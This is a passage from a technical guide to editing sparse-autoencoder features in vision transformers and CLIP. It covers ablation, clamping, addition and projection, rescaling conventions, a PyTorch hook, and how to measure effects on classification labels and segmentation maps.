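The edit has to follow the decoder direction, not the encoder's weights for the same feature. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) treat the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator, and don't expect the encoder weights to represent the features cleanly. In the example, the encoder could compute the value of feature 2 with the weights $(0, 1.25)$ and an offset of −0.5, since $1.25 \times 2 - 0.5 = 2$. Those weights are perpendicular to $d_1$, so feature 1 doesn't affect the result, as it shouldn't in a good detector. But they point in a different direction from $d_2$, so subtracting along them would be a different edit.

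### Keeping or dropping the error

An experimenter who forgets step 5 passes on only the decoded vector. Ablating feature 2 then gives $(1.5, 0)$ and a logit of 1.5, a fall of 5.5 instead of 4.4. The extra 1.1 comes from losing $e$, because encoding and decoding $x$ without editing either feature also lowers the logit by 1.1, from 7 to 5.9.

In real models the error can be large. Stevens and colleagues add it back, a step they took from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The SAEs in that paper, trained on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error. The error can also affect the model's output. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* studies how a language model, Gemma 2 2B, picks the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate".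 Removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs did much more damage than removing those at the MLP and attention outputs. Most ViT edits also take place in the residual stream, so dropping the error there could easily outweigh the effect of editing a single feature.

Another option is to leave the error out of both sides of the comparison. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for an aircraft classifier built on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network rather than a ViT. The experiment zeroes a feature, decodes, and passes the result on to the classifier. The baseline run encodes and decodes without changing any feature, so comparing the two runs separates the feature's effect from the SAE's distortion. In the worked example, the baseline logit is 5.9 and the ablated one is 1.5, so the difference is again 4.4. If the network after the edit is nonlinear,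 the two methods can disagree, because this one measures the feature's effect in a model that is already running on distorted input. Keeping the error is the better default because the unedited run is then the model's ordinary behaviour.

Keeping the error may leave in some of the concept that the experimenter wants to remove. In the example, $e = (0.3, 0.4)$ is half of $d_2$. The vector therefore contains 2.5 units of that direction on top of feature 1, but the encoder gave it an activation of only 2, the same kind of shrinkage that Bal measured in a toy network. Ablation removes those 2 units and leaves the other half unit. Dropping $e$ would finish the removal here without removing anything else, but only because the example's error contains nothing else. A real error vector mixes leftovers from many features with structure that the dictionary never learned. A small effect after ablation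 may therefore mean that the model makes little use of the concept, or that the SAE left part of the concept in $e$.

### SAEs trained on rescaled vectors

The formula so far assumes that the SAE works on the same vectors as the ViT. Often it doesn't. Stevens and colleagues describe subtracting the mean activation vector $\mu$ and then scaling each vector to length 1 before training. The SAE receives

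$$u = \frac{x - \mu}{s}, \qquad s = \lVert x - \mu \rVert$$

and the edit in its space is $u' = u + (f'_j - f_j)\,d_j$. Multiplying by $s$ and adding $\mu$ converts the result back:

$$x' = \mu + s\,u' = x + s\,(f'_j - f_j)\,d_j$$

The mean cancels, but the factor $s$ remains, and it must be the value saved from the original token before the edit. If a token's centred vector has length 20 and the feature value is 0.3, removing the feature should move the vector by 6 units. Code that omits $s$ moves it by only 0.3, and the experimenter may well conclude that the feature has no effect.

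Templeton and colleagues instead multiply all vectors by one constant, $k$, chosen to make the average squared length equal to the number of coordinates. In a ViT with 768 coordinates, that would mean a typical length of about 28. The edit becomes

$$x' = x + \frac{1}{k}\,(f'_j - f_j)\,d_j$$

A feature value of 5 always stands for the same distance if one constant scales the whole dataset, but for a fixed share of the token's own length if each vector is scaled separately. With per-vector scaling, clamping a feature to one value everywhere therefore moves long vectors further than short ones. This matters in CLIP, where Joseph and colleagues observe some patch tokens with unusually high norms.

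The units of a feature value also depend on the length of its decoder direction. Stevens and colleagues reset every direction to length 1 after each training step, so the change in the feature value equals the distance moved, apart from $s$. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary during training and afterwards multiply each feature value by the length of its direction. A strength that works for one SAE therefore can't be copied to another without checking both conventions.

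Published descriptions of these settings are not always reliable. OSU NLP Group's *Package saev*, the documentation for Stevens's software, recommends turning off the scaling of means and norms because the code for it had a bug. Someone who downloads a trained SAE should look up the settings for that file. A quick test is to reconstruct the activations of some ordinary photographs, since the wrong scaling will probably make the error much larger than it was in training.

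### Five kinds of edit

The choice of $f'_j$ determines what the experiment tests. The table gives the edited vector for an SAE trained on unscaled activations with decoder directions of length 1. The last column continues the worked example by editing feature 2, starting from a logit of 7. In this example, the feature's mean value is 0.5, and the clamp value $c$ and the added amount $\alpha$ are both 5.

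| Edit | Edited vector | Question | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $x - f_j d_j$ | Does the output depend on the amount of the feature in this image? | 2.6 |
| Mean replacement | $x + (\bar f_j - f_j)\,d_j$ | Does the output depend on how far this image departs from the average? | 3.7 |
| Clamping | $x + (c - f_j)\,d_j$ | What is the output when the feature has the value $c$, whatever the image? | 13.6 |
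| Addition | $x + \alpha\,d_j$ | How does the output respond to a push of fixed size? | 18 |
| Projection | $x - (x \cdot d_j)\,d_j$ | Does the output depend on anything along this direction, whatever its source? | −0.48 |

Zero ablation suits a sparse feature because the feature is already zero on most tokens. Mean replacement comes from work on components that are always active. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* uses it to remove the information a component carries about a specific input while keeping the component's average contribution. For a rare feature, the two edits are nearly the same. If a feature fires on 1% of patches with an average value of 5 when active, its overall mean is 0.05. If it fires on 60% of patches with the same active average, its overall mean is 3. Setting a feature this common to zero everywhere removes an input that later layers usually receive, and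 the output may change for that reason alone. Mean replacement avoids this, but it also adds some of the feature to patches that had none.

Clamping overwrites the value, so the size of the move depends on where the feature started. Jørgensen and Hansen write it with a mask $m$ that is 1 for the chosen feature and 0 for all others:

$$f' = f \odot (1 - m) + c\,m$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They then decode and add the error back, as in the six steps. Their experiments were on Gemma 2, where they tried clamp values from 100 to 575 and selected the best one for each feature separately, because they didn't expect one strength to suit them all. Joseph and colleagues used a single value, 150, for all the features in their steering survey. Their decoder directions have length 1, so in the SAE's units a feature that was silent moves the vector by 150. The single value makes the procedure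 uniform, but it may be a modest push for one feature and an extreme one for another, and a very strong push can take the vector far from anything that real images produce.

A clamp can also be negative. OSU NLP Group's *Module contrib.semseg* describes a segmentation test that sets a feature to −2 times its maximum observed value. An SAE with a ReLU never produces negative values, so this is a much stronger intervention than zero ablation. If the maximum is 5 and a patch has the value 3, zero ablation moves the patch's vector by 3 units and the negative clamp moves it by 13. On a patch where the feature is inactive, zero ablation does nothing, but the negative clamp still moves the vector by 10. The test therefore alters every patch, with or without sand, so a change on the patches without sand would not show that zero ablation has side effects. Stevens and colleagues' interactive tool also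 lets users push values in both directions, so "suppressed" in this literature does not always mean "set to zero".

Addition and clamping are easy to confuse because they have the same effect on patches where the feature was inactive. Where the feature was already active, addition changes the existing activation by a set amount and preserves the differences between patches, while clamping removes them. Addition also requires only the feature's direction, not an encoder, so it works equally well for directions that don't come from an SAE.

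Projection removes more than the feature. In the worked example, the component of $x$ along $d_2$ is

$$x \cdot d_2 = 3 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 = 3.4$$

although the feature value is only 2. After zero ablation, the vector $(1.8, 0.4)$ still has a component of 1.4 along $d_2$. Of this, 0.9 comes from feature 1, whose direction overlaps with $d_2$, and 0.5 comes from the error. Setting a feature to zero thus doesn't delete its direction from the activation vector, and a later layer that reads along $d_2$ will still find something there.

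Projecting $d_2$ out gives $(0.96, -0.72)$, which has no component along $d_2$, but the edit also cancels part of feature 1. It moves the vector by 3.4 units, exactly as clamping feature 2 at −1.4 would. Zero ablation more directly tests a claim about the SAE's "blue feathers" feature. Projection is needed to show that no information along a direction reaches the next layer, even though it changes other features too. Neither edit shows that the concept is gone from the model, because the same information may lie along other directions.

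### Adding is not the reverse of removing

With a linear head, adding a unit of a feature raises the logit by exactly as much as removing a unit lowers it. This symmetry disappears once nonlinear layers come between the edit and the output.

Removing a feature and adding it can reveal different effects, as two small circuits show. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ take only the values 0 and 1, and a later layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only if both are present. In an image with both features, removing $a$ changes the result from 1 to 0, but in an image with neither, adding $a$ leaves it at 0. Now suppose the later layer computes $\min(1, a + b)$, so that either feature is enough. Removing $a$ in an image with both then has no effect, while adding it in an image with neither changes the result from 0 to 1. An experimenter who ran only one of these tests would miss the effect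 of $a$ in one of the circuits.

Something like the first case appears in *Module contrib.classification*, the documentation for Stevens and colleagues' classification experiments. In a photograph of a sunflower, turning up a feature that fires on pagodas and similar buildings made "lotus" the most likely class. The label changed to "bonsai" only after the user also turned up a feature for potted plants. If the user had turned up only the pagoda feature, it would have looked irrelevant to "bonsai". This is one hand-picked picture, but it shows that the effect of adding a feature can depend on what else is present.

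Ablation and addition also start from different kinds of image. An image that contains blue feathers usually also contains a beak, a wing and other features that go with them, and ablation removes only "blue feathers" from that group. Adding "blue feathers" to a picture of a car combines it with features it rarely appears with in training, so the result is poor evidence about how the later layers recognise birds.

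To remove a feature, the experimenter subtracts the amount the encoder gives for each token, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. To add a feature, the experimenter has to choose both the strength and the tokens. A feature that fails at one strength may work at three times that strength, so a single failed addition proves little, and a comparison with other directions is fair only if the strengths match. A positive result also needs careful wording, because "adding 20 units to every patch changed the label" is a narrower finding than "the feature causes the label".

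### Which tokens to edit

For zero ablation, editing all patches is the safest choice because, as the previous section explained, it doesn't change patches where the feature is inactive. The other edits do change those patches. For example, clamping a "sand" feature at a high value on all patches also activates it on the patches showing the sky, the sea and the people on the beach. To test how the model responds to sand in one particular spot, the experimenter has to restrict the edit to the patches there.

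Editing a feature at a patch token directly affects a segmentation head, although attention in any remaining layers also spreads some of the change to other patches. When a classifier uses the CLS token, the edit reaches it only through that attention.

In the blue jay experiment there was only one opportunity for this. According to *Module contrib.classification*, the SAE works on the patch tokens of layer 11, and the classifier reads the CLS token of layer 12. In a single attention head of that last layer, the CLS token collects

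$$\sum_i a_i\, V\, \mathrm{LN}(x_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight that the CLS token gives to token $i$, LN is layer normalisation, and $V$ is the head's linear map. An edit to patch $i$ changes its own term in proportion to $a_i$. It can also change the attention weights themselves, because the model computes them from the same vectors. The MLP of layer 12 then processes the collected information in the CLS token. What that MLP does to the patch tokens comes too late to affect the classifier.

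If attention were even over the 197 tokens, each patch would supply about 0.5% of what the CLS token collects, and editing 20 patches would affect about 10% of the total. Real attention is uneven, so a few patches on the bird may count for much more. Editing patches was enough to change the output for the blue jay image, where the probability of "blue jay" fell from 0.49 to 0.10 and that of "Clark's nutcracker" rose from 0.15 to 0.31.

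The aircraft experiment has a simpler version of the same problem. Its network averages a 7 by 7 grid of locations before classifying, and the experiment zeroed a feature either at its single strongest location or at all 49. Averaging divides a one-location edit by 49, so we should expect that edit to have a weak effect even if the feature matters a great deal across the whole picture.

An experimenter can also edit the CLS token itself. This affects the classifier most directly, but it tests how the model uses information it has already gathered, not where in the image that information came from. It also requires an SAE whose training data included CLS tokens.

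Differences in layer numbering can cause mistakes here. Stevens and colleagues count from 1, so their layer 11 is the second-to-last of 12, but Joseph and colleagues count from 0, so their layer 11 is the last. No attention follows the last layer's output, so an edit there can change CLIP's word probabilities only through the CLS token, even if it also alters patches.

### A forward hook

In PyTorch, the usual software for this work, a forward hook is a function that receives a layer's output and can replace it before the next layer runs. The pseudocode below ablates feature `j` on all patch tokens, for an SAE trained on centred vectors of length 1.

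```python
def edit(layer, inputs, output):
    x = output.clone()                    # image, token, coordinate
    p = x[:, n_extra:]                    # skip CLS and other extra tokens
    s = (p - mu).norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
    f = sae.encode((p - mu) / s)[..., j]  # current feature values
    f_new = 0 * f                         # zero ablation
    x[:, n_extra:] = p + s * (f_new - f)[..., None] * d[j]
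    return x

before = model(image)
hook = model.layers[k].register_forward_hook(edit)
after = model(image)
hook.remove()
effect = after - before
```

The code needs no separate term for the reconstruction error because the short formula preserves it automatically. For an SAE trained on unscaled vectors, `mu` is 0 and `s` is 1. Setting `f_new` to a constant clamps the feature, and setting it to `f + alpha` adds a fixed amount. The hook has to be at exactly the point in the layer where the SAE's training vectors were taken, since vectors before and after a normalisation step are not interchangeable.

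The variable `n_extra` is 1 for a model whose only extra token is CLS. Some versions of DINOv2 also have register tokens, which are learned tokens that belong to no patch. If `n_extra` doesn't count them, the edit lands on the wrong part of the image. Setting `f_new = f` should reproduce the original output exactly, and replacing `f_new - f` with a large constant should change it. If the second test doesn't change a classifier's output, there is probably no attention layer after the edit to carry it from the patches to the CLS token.

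## Measuring changes in class labels and segmentation maps

A trained classification head gives every class a logit, and the label is the class with the highest logit. After an edit, an experimenter can check whether the label changed or measure how much the logits changed. These two checks can give quite different impressions of the same feature.

### Label flips, logits and margins

$z_c$ is the logit of the true class before the edit, and $z'_c$ is the same logit afterwards. The rival class $r$ is one that the experimenter chose before running the edit.

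| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Label flip | The class with the highest logit is different after the edit |
| Change in the true-class logit | $z'_c - z_c$ |
| Change in the margin | $(z'_c - z'_r) - (z_c - z_r)$ |

Flips are the easiest to explain, but they depend on how close the image was to the boundary between two classes. Suppose an edit lowers the margin by 2. An image that started with a margin of 1.5 gets a new label, while one that started at 6 keeps its label, even though both margins fell by the same amount. An experimenter can therefore get a higher flip rate from a weak edit on ambiguous photographs than from a strong edit on easy ones.

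The true-class logit can show changes that are too small to flip the label. However, it can also change when the probabilities don't, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If an edit lowers every logit by 3, the true-class logit falls by 3 but all the probabilities stay the same. The margin, which is the difference between the true-class logit and another class's logit, avoids this problem because a shift common to both cancels. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* reports both the true-class logit and the margin for its aircraft classifier.

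The experimenter should name the rival class in advance because, when the true class loses probability, some other class must gain it. With 200 classes, at least one that gains will usually seem to make sense. A hypothesis about blue feathers should predict which species gains, and that the margin between two species without any blue will barely change. The second prediction is a check for side effects.

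If a source gives only probabilities, the margin is still easy to recover, since

$$z_c - z_r = \ln \frac{p_c}{p_r}$$

### Four bird photographs

Stevens and colleagues ran their classification experiments on CUB-2011, which contains photographs of 200 bird species. They kept a base-sized CLIP model frozen and trained a linear head on the CLS token of its final layer. The head labels 79.9% of the validation photographs correctly. They trained their SAE, which has 24,576 features, on layer 11 activations from ImageNet, so they didn't tailor it to CUB-2011.

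They give four examples in which suppressing one feature changes the predicted species:

| Photograph | Suppressed feature | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace on the chest | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case the new label is a similar bird that lacks the suppressed marking. The gray kingbird has a gray chest where the tropical kingbird has a yellow one, and the field sparrow shares the finch's wing bands but has no red.

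In the blue jay photograph from the previous section, the probability of "blue jay" fell from 0.49 to 0.10 and that of "Clark's nutcracker" rose from 0.15 to 0.31. The margin between them went from about 1.2 to about −1.1, a change of −2.3. That is a substantial effect, but the label flipped partly because the photograph started fairly close to the boundary. If the model had begun with 0.98 for the jay and 0.01 for the nutcracker, the same change in margin would have left the jay ahead by about ten to one, and the label would not have changed.

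Most of the nutcracker's gain follows from the blue jay's fall. If the edit had lowered only the blue jay's logit, the softmax would have shared out the lost probability among the other species in proportion to what they already had, raising the nutcracker from 0.15 to about 0.26. It reached 0.31, so only a small part of the rise comes from the edit favouring the nutcracker over the other 198 species. This fits the hypothesis that blue feathers count as evidence for a blue jay. It is weaker support for the idea that the model now treats the bird as a nutcracker, because any edit that lowered the blue jay's probability would have raised the nutcracker's.

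Stevens and colleagues chose these photographs as illustrations. They don't report how often suppressing "blue feathers" changes the label across all the blue jays in CUB, or how often suppressing a random feature does. Their project page says that SAEs can "reliably identify and manipulate interpretable visual features", but showing reliability would require such rates. They have since revised and retitled the preprint, and its new abstract calls the experiments "qualitative, falsifiable demonstrations", which is a fair description.

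To get a rate, an experimenter would run the edit on every validation image of the species and report the share of flips, the share that went to the named rival, and the distribution of margin changes. The head misclassifies about one photograph in five before any edit, so a flip on one of those images might be a correction. The experimenter can leave those images out or report them separately, but should decide which before seeing the results.

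### Suppressing a class across a whole test set

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) measured accuracy over a full test set, using a different kind of edit. The models were the convolutional network ResNet-18 and a base-sized ViT, both fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For the ViT, Flovik trained an SAE on the CLS token after the last transformer block. Its encoder has no ReLU, so feature values can be negative. For each class, Flovik chose the feature whose average value on that class was furthest from zero.

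SALVE then changes the head's weights permanently and leaves the activations alone. To suppress feature $j$, it computes

$$w'_{ck} = w_{ck}\,\max(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,|D_{kj}|)$$

where $w_{ck}$ is the weight that connects coordinate $k$ of the activation vector to class $c$, $D_{kj}$ is coordinate $k$ of the feature's decoder direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Coordinates that are large in the decoder direction lose most of their influence.

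In the ViT, suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left the other nine classes largely unaffected. Edits for the other classes worked similarly. As $\alpha$ increased, accuracy on churches at first stayed stable and then dropped sharply. We should expect this from a measure based on flips, because the margins can shrink steadily for some time before enough of them cross zero to affect accuracy.

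The edit isn't equivalent to ablating the feature, though. Scaling the weights has the same effect on the logits as scaling the coordinates of the activation vector. In the previous section's example, the vector is $(3, 2)$ and the decoder direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the coordinates are scaled by 0.7 and 0.6, and the vector becomes $(2.1, 1.2)$. The shift of $(-0.9, -0.8)$ isn't parallel to the decoder direction, and its size doesn't depend on the feature's value. The edit therefore still changes the logits for an image without the feature if its activation vector is large in the same coordinates.

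A large enough $\alpha$ also sets every weight to zero wherever the decoder direction has a nonzero coordinate. If the direction has no zero coordinates, only the biases remain, and the model gives every image the same label. Near-zero accuracy on one class is therefore easy to achieve. It is more informative that the model still did well on the other nine classes at the strength that eliminated "church".

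Flovik also tried to measure how much each class relies on its main feature. The critical threshold $\alpha_{\mathrm{crit}}$ is the smallest strength that brings the class logit, without its bias, down to zero. While none of the factors has reached zero, the logit falls in a straight line, which gives the estimate

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{crit}} \approx \frac{\sum_k w_{ck}\,x_k}{\sum_k |D_{kj}|\,w_{ck}\,x_k}$$

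In the example, with head weights $(1, 2)$, the straight-line estimate is $7/5 = 1.4$. At that strength the logit is still 0.48, because the factor for the second coordinate has already reached zero and can't fall further. The logit reaches zero at about 1.67, when the factor for the first coordinate is also zero. Something similar happened in the ViT, where the straight-line estimate was invalid for most images, though it was usually valid for ResNet-18.

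Flovik compared these thresholds with the strength at which accuracy on the class falls to 50%. In the ViT, labels typically flipped well before the logit reached zero. Flovik suggests this is because of the ViT's curved representation space and less confident outputs, and also notes that a label flips as soon as any competing class overtakes it. A logit of zero has no special meaning for a softmax, so a threshold based on the class's margin over its closest competitor would probably predict flips better. Comparing thresholds between classes is also risky, because the training objective doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions. Doubling a direction's length halves the threshold without changing the classifier.

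As a baseline, Flovik subtracted a fixed multiple of the decoder direction from every ResNet-18 activation vector. This also reduced the target class's accuracy to near zero with little damage to the others. Only a linear head follows the edit, so adding the same vector to every image's activations shifts each class's logit by a constant, as changing the biases would. At sufficient strength, any direction that lowers the "church" logit relative to another class's will stop the model from predicting "church". The experiment shows that the SAE found a direction aligned with the class, but that direction could have been read from the head's weights.

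Two of the ResNet-18 results are still useful for planning a similar test on a ViT. Ten SAEs with different random starts learned different features, yet gave nearly identical suppression curves. This is reassuring after the instability described earlier, although any SAE can easily find roughly the same class directions when there are only ten well-separated classes. When Flovik suppressed a "tower" feature that responds to both churches and tower-like petrol pumps, accuracy fell for petrol pumps, hardly changed for churches, and rose slightly for chain saws. An average over the ten classes would have hidden this pattern. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, strong edits damaged the other classes more than they had on Imagenette.

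### Edits with more of the network after them

The seven ablations in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* test more of the ViT's own computation because they remove features in layer 9. Besides graffiti for "freight car", the targets included bird feeders for "hummingbird", eucalyptus for "koala", water jets for "fireboat", and tennis courts or players for "racket". The prediction for each edit is that the classifier will rely less on the surroundings and still recognise the object.

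The small drop in overall accuracy reported earlier, from 84.9% to 84.8%, does not rule out severe side effects. With 1,000 classes, accuracy on one class could fall from 85% to zero and lower overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Listing the classes by how much their accuracy changed would make such a drop obvious.

Another approach is to report accuracy for groups of images in which a cue is misleading. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) does this for a linear head on CLIP, using the Waterbirds photographs. The head correctly labels 98% of land birds on land backgrounds but only 48% of waterbirds on land, apparently because it treats the background as evidence about the bird. The researchers removed background features found with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but model how features in one layer contribute to later layers. They report a 23% improvement for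 waterbirds on land, compared with 5% using SAE features. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen active features.

Reporting results for land birds as well is a sensible precaution, since an edit that only made the head predict "waterbird" more often would also raise accuracy on the weak group. But both groups have land backgrounds, so the comparison can't show whether the edit makes the head worse at classifying birds photographed on water. Joseph and colleagues also measure accuracy on the worst group, for CLIP without a trained head.

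An experimenter should confirm that the unedited model makes a mistake before trying to correct it, since an edit can't remove reliance on a cue that the model never used. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped its Waterbirds test because its DINOv2, SigLIP and ordinary ViT models didn't seem to have learned the link between background and bird, so the scores were mostly noise.

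For ImageNet, the same study uses Targeted Probe Perturbation, which tests whether an SAE keeps the features for different classes separate. The test disturbs the features tied to one class and checks whether this harms classification of that class more than the others. The researchers average the score over random subsets of ten classes and set it to zero when simple classifiers built on a few SAE features perform too poorly, with a cutoff of around 0.1. This rule is sensible because editing useless features would have few side effects simply by having little effect at all.

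### Removing sand, beds and cars from a segmentation map

A segmentation map has a label for every patch, so one edited image gives hundreds of outputs to compare. Stevens and colleagues used a base-sized DINOv2 model with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which divides a 224-pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid. They trained an SAE on the model's layer 11 and a linear head on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with a class label for each region.

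The head scores 35.1 on mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU for one class is the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap, divided by the area that either covers, and mIoU averages this over the classes. A perfect map would score 100. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that 35.1 is far from the best available but consider it good enough for studying feature edits.

In their main example, they suppressed a "sand" feature on all patches of a beach scene. The head then labelled the former sand patches "earth, ground" and "water", and the other patches did not change meaningfully. In other pictures, suppressing a painting feature or a toilet feature removed that object from the segmentation map with little effect elsewhere. After they suppressed a "bed" feature, the head labelled the pillows "pillow" and the bedspread "table".

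Stevens and colleagues call "earth" and "water" good second choices for sand. "Earth" clearly is one, and "pillow" is an excellent label for a pillow. "Table" is harder to defend as a label for a bedspread, and someone who had written down the expected labels in advance would probably have counted it as a miss.

In the car example, suppressing a "car"-like feature removed all the cars from a street scene, but also a van. ADE20K has separate labels for cars and vans, so losing the van is a side effect if the hypothesis was that the feature supports the label "car". If the hypothesis was that it represents road vehicles in general, losing the van is part of the target effect, and the feature needs a broader name. Because the picture fits both hypotheses, an experimenter would have to choose one beforehand and test it on other pictures with vans, trucks and buses to decide between them.

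Stevens and colleagues conclude from these examples that the features are functionally independent, because removing one leaves the rest of the scene intact. The strength of this evidence depends on the strength of the edit. Zero ablation does not edit sky patches where "sand" is inactive, so the sky would usually survive even if the sand direction overlapped heavily with other features. An unchanged sky is more informative if the edit pushed the feature below zero. A more demanding test would examine features active on the same patches, for instance by checking whether wet sand still counts as wet after the edit.

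These are again chosen pictures, without rates or random controls.

### Counting patches

A quantitative version of the test is fairly simple. Let $T$ be the patches that the head gives the target label, such as "sand", before the edit. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the label of patch $i$ before the edit and $\hat{y}'_i$ its label afterwards. The two basic rates are

$$\text{target change} = \frac{\#\{i \in T : \hat{y}'_i \neq \hat{y}_i\}}{\#T}, \qquad \text{others kept} = \frac{\#\{i \notin T : \hat{y}'_i = \hat{y}_i\}}{\#\{i \notin T\}}$$

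Here $\#$ means the number of patches. A specific edit should score high on both rates. Neither is enough on its own, since an edit that scrambles the whole image changes every target patch, and an edit that does nothing leaves all the other patches unchanged.

OSU NLP Group documents nearly the same test for DINOv2 and all ADE20K classes, but it measures the share of other patches that change rather than the share that stay the same. The plan compares hand-picked features, automatically chosen features, random SAE features and random directions. The documentation includes no results.

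Both rates start from the head's own predictions, so they measure how the edit changes the model's behaviour, whether or not those predictions were right. A patch that goes from "sky" to "sea" counts as a change among the other patches, those not originally labelled "sand". Counting only the patches that became or stopped being "sand" would miss it.

The code in OSU NLP Group's *Module contrib.semseg.quantitative* pools patches from all classes before calculating the share that changed, so common classes such as walls and sky dominate the result. Suppose edits change 100 of 1,000 wall patches and all 10 lamp patches. The pooled rate is 110 out of 1,010, or 11%, but the average of the two class rates is 55%. The code also records which labels the changed patches received, so researchers can test a prediction such as "sand becomes earth".

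The experimenter should also report each class's IoU before and after the edit, measured against the correct labels. The average across classes (mIoU) is nearly useless on its own for a single feature. If an edit reduced the IoU of one of 150 classes from a typical 35 to zero, mIoU would fall by only about 0.23 points, from 35.1 to 34.9. A fall in mIoU also doesn't separate the intended effect from unintended damage, because removing "sand" is supposed to lower the IoU of sand.

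### A 16 by 16 example

In an invented example, a beach photograph has 256 patches, whose correct labels are sand for 64, water for 72, sky for 80 and person for 40. Before the edit, the head labels every sky and person patch correctly. It labels 60 patches "sand", of which 56 are sand and 4 are water. It labels 76 patches "water", of which 68 are water and 8 are sand.

The experimenter predicts that removing the "sand" feature will turn sand into "earth". After the edit:

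- 36 of the 60 "sand" patches become "earth", and all of them are really sand.
- 12 become "water", of which 4 really are water.
- 12 stay "sand".
- Among the 196 other patches, 6 person patches become "earth" and the rest keep their labels.

The edit changed the labels of 48 of the 60 target patches (80%), and 36 of those 48 (75%) received the predicted label. Of the 196 other patches, 190 (97%) kept their labels, but the six that changed were all person patches, which is 15% of the patches in that class. The experimenter should find out why, perhaps by checking whether the feature also fires on bare skin.

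For sand before the edit, the intersection is 56 patches. The union is 60 predicted plus 64 correct patches, minus the 56 counted twice, which makes 68. The IoU is therefore 56/68, or 0.82. The other values follow in the same way:

| Class | IoU before | IoU after |
|---|---|---|
| Sand | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Water | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Sky | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Person | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Mean of the four | 0.92 | 0.71 |

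About three quarters of the fall in the mean comes from sand, the class the experimenter wanted to lower. The IoU for water hardly changes because the edit corrected 4 of its patches and wrongly added 8 others. The table leaves out "earth", which isn't in the photograph. Over a full dataset, the 42 false "earth" patches would lower the IoU of that class too.

The 256 patches in a photograph like this are not independent tests, because neighbouring patches show the same sand and tend to change together. The experimenter should therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole images. Recording the margin between "sand" and "earth" on each patch also helps to show whether the 12 patches that kept their label came close to changing or were unaffected by the edit.

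To calculate mIoU over pixels, Stevens and colleagues enlarge the 16 by 16 grid of logits to the full image by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring patches. A pixel near the edge of the sand can therefore change its label because a neighbouring patch changed. Counting label changes in patches before the enlargement avoids this.

### How an edit reaches unedited patches

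The 6 person patches might have changed even if the "sand" feature was zero on all of them, because attention after the edit can carry the change over from the sand patches.

Suppose one attention head draws 20% of the information it gives a person patch from the sand patches. Along some direction, each sand patch supplies a value of 3 before the edit and 1 after it. The person patch then receives $0.2 \times (3 - 1) = 0.4$ less along this direction, although the edit was not applied to the person patch's own vector. If that drop is enough to raise the score for "earth" above the score for "person", the patch's label changes.

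The attention weights can also change, and each patch's weights add up to 1. If the person patch's attention to the sand drops from 20% to 10%, its attention to the rest of the image must rise by 10 percentage points. This changes the information it receives from the sky and water patches, even though the edit didn't alter them.

In the experiments by Stevens and colleagues, only one layer follows the edit, so its effect spreads between patches only once. The effect of an edit at layer 6 of a 12-layer model would spread through six more layers, and the patches whose labels change may overlap little with the patches where the feature was active.

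The experimenter can measure how much attention contributes by saving each patch's attention output from the unedited run and reusing it in the edited one. The edit can then affect a patch only through that patch's own vector. Any further change that appears when the edited run recomputes attention must have come through attention.

Whether this spread counts as a side effect depends on the hypothesis. A model might reasonably use a beach as evidence that the water beside it is "sea" and not "lake". If removing "sand" changes the water's label from "sea" to "lake", the edit may have revealed that the model really uses this context. An experimenter who expects this should include the water patches in the prediction.

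## Changing CLIP's classifications by suppressing or amplifying features

Joseph and colleagues amplified thousands of CLIP features one at a time to see which words each would produce. They also suppressed groups of features to stop hair colour, backgrounds and written text from misleading the model.

### A score for steering

Joseph and colleagues gave CLIP a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Let $P_i(v)$ be the probability of word $v$ for image $i$ before the edit, and $\tilde P_i(v)$ the probability afterwards. The steerability of feature $j$, averaged over a set of images $I$, is

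$$S_j = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \sum_{v} \left(\tilde P_i(v) - P_i(v)\right)^2$$

The formula in the paper has no sum over words, so taken literally it gives 5,000 numbers for each feature. The paper's explanation of the score only works if the formula includes that sum.

Suppose that CLIP starts with almost no probability on any single word, and that the edit makes $n$ words share all of it equally. Each of those words rises from about 0 to $1/n$, so the score is

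$$n \times \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}$$

A feature that puts all the probability on one word scores 1, and one that splits it evenly among ten words scores 0.10. Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if it scores above 0.10, which for an even split means fewer than ten words.

In the simple case, CLIP's probability is spread over many words before the edit. If CLIP had instead given "beach" a probability of 0.6, an edit that scattered this probability over thousands of words would score about 0.36 just for removing "beach". Moving all the probability from one word to another would score 2. A high score shows a large change, but not necessarily towards a particular word, so the experimenter still has to check which words gained probability.

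### What the survey found

The researchers tested 12,000 of the 49,152 features in the layer 11 dictionary, with each feature fixed at 150, and 1,322 (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these put essentially all the probability on one word, as the "dragon" feature did, while some features spread it over hundreds or thousands of words.

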